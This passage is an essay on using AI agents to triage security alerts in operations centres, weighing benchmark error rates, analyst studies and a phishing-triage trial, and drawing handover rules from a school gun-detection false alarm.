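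Network security centres struggle with the number of alerts they receive. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on the problem, cites a 2022 study of analysts' views with "99% False Positives" in its title. If that figure were literally true, 10,000 alerts would include 100 real attacks. At ten minutes per alert, an analyst would need more than 200 eight-hour shifts to check them all.

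AI assistants can shorten this work by ranking the alerts, gathering and summarising the evidence, or closing alerts themselves. Some of the ranking methods the survey cites use an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate one alert from the rest. Unusual alerts take fewer splits, so they go to the top of the list. However, an unusual alert isn't necessarily malicious, and alerts from an attacker who imitates everyday traffic may end up near the bottom.

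*SIR-Bench* (2026) used 475 real incidents and 319 false alarms to test an AI agent that investigates incidents. On average over ten runs, the agent missed 14 of the incidents (2.9%) and treated 85 of the false alarms (26.6%) as real. If the agent were allowed to close alerts in the example, the same rates would mean that it closed about 7,260 of the 9,900 harmless alerts and three of the 100 attacks. Analysts would still have to check about 2,740 alerts, about one in 28 of them an attack. This would take 57 shifts instead of 208, but nobody would look at the three attacks that the agent had closed. Letting the agent close alerts resembles alarm-only viewing at an airport. If it only ranked them, an analyst could still find those three attacks, though probably late.

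The real numbers could be quite different, because the benchmark had a far higher share of real incidents (about 60%) than the example, and the agent's performance varied with the type of attack. For brute-force attacks, in which someone tries many passwords, it found 99.3% of the incidents but rejected only 61% of the false alarms. *SIR-Bench* also reports that experienced analysts find 85–90% of real incidents and reject 70–80% of false alarms. But these figures come from operational data, not from analysts judging the same cases, so they can't establish that the agent is better.

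### Analysts working with AI

Many analysts don't want software to make these decisions. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) identified 15 uses for large language models in a qualitative study of 25 people across the full range of SOC roles. Most participants valued the models for repetitive work, such as writing reports and summarising threat news, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Over-reliance was a central worry. These are opinions, and analysts have an interest in keeping the core of their job, but they also know how their centres work.

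*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) went further and put an assistant into use in a working SOC. Researchers embedded there found that analysts kept collecting evidence from several systems by hand, and built an AI companion that gathers the evidence and drafts the report but leaves the verdict to the analyst. Two of the embedded researchers first used it for their own triage. Experienced analysts then used it for the final four months of the study, after a briefing on its limitations. Use was voluntary, and only analysts whom the managers considered experienced took part, so the trial gives little evidence about beginners or people who have to use such a tool. Analysts who reach the verdict themselves can still get it wrong, because a companion that leaves out one log entry can make an attack look harmless.

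The largest measured gains come from a randomised controlled trial at Microsoft. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) compared analysts who worked with and without the company's AI agent to sort emails that users had reported as phishing. The agent ranked the emails by priority and explained its verdicts. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. They also spent 53% more time on malicious emails.

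Much of the gain per minute could come from the order of the queue. If 10 of 100 reported emails are malicious and an analyst has time to read 20 in random order, those 20 will contain two malicious emails on average. If the agent places eight of the ten among the first 20, the analyst can find four times as many without reading faster or judging better. However, emails at the bottom may wait a long time before anyone checks them.

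If the 77% gain is relative to the control group's accuracy, that group can't have been right on more than about 56% of the emails, because 1.77 × 56.5% is already 100%. Analysts who do better on their own have less to gain. Bono found that analysts did not automatically accept the agent's verdicts of "malicious", which is reassuring about false alarms. Accepting a wrong "harmless" verdict is more dangerous, because it ends the investigation of a real attack. Microsoft sells the agent, so an independent trial would be more useful than another one by the company.

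### Rules for the handover

There is some evidence for three rules about the judgement that comes before a handover:

- A person should verify an alarm before anyone acts on it. Baltimore County's figures show that this prevents a very large number of needless police calls, though not how many true alarms it stops.
- Analysts should see the most suspicious cases first, with the reasons. Bono found that the ranking and the explanations both made analysts more efficient, but only for phishing emails and with the vendor's own product.
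- Managers should test the verifiers with known true alarms, since baggage screeners dismissed many of these. Nobody seems to have measured this for gun-detection cameras.

The rules for the handover itself are inferences, mostly from Kenwood, and no experiment has compared handovers with and without them.

The alert should have one status that everyone sees in the same place. At Kenwood, the video and its cancellation came separately. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so everyone sees an alert in the same format. An even safer design would print "cancelled" across the picture, so anyone who enlarged it would still see the word. A screenshot taken before the cancellation would still look like a live alert, so every image should also carry the time and a link to the current status.

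A cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert, and everyone they have told since. Omnilert says it notified all the recipients at Kenwood, but the principal overlooked the message and the precinct's officers were outside the system. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's warning that schools lose control of the notifications once the police are involved. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* proposes that cancellations go into the police dispatch system automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before they send anyone. The Committee represents the students and so isn't neutral, but under its proposal the police would have learned of the cancellation at Kenwood whether or not the principal saw it.

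Sending alerts to fewer people would also help. If 15 people each have an independent 1% chance of overlooking a cancellation, there is a 14% chance that at least one of them will. With five people, the chance is 5%. The inspector general advised the schools to review how many people receive alerts.

One named person should decide, and everyone else should know how to reach them. The protocol at Kenwood gave the decision to the safety department, but the principal apparently tried to contact safety staff before learning of the cancellation. The alert should show who is deciding and a phone number that somebody answers. Omnilert says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", which goes slightly too far, since the verifiers can be wrong. A principal who sees a gun through the window should call the police at once. Someone who has only the picture from the cancelled alert should have to speak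 to the person who cancelled it before calling the police.

That person should also record the reason for the judgement. "Crisp bag in right hand, visible in the second image" takes a few seconds to type, and it lets an officer on the way to the school check the judgement. In a SOC, the next analyst can see from the same kind of note whether an alert was closed because the administrator confirmed the login or only because it looked familiar. If new evidence turns up, a colleague can see which part of the reasoning no longer holds.

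A school or a SOC can safely test its handover by sending a practice alert, cancelling it after two minutes, and then asking every recipient and the dispatcher what they think the alert's status is.
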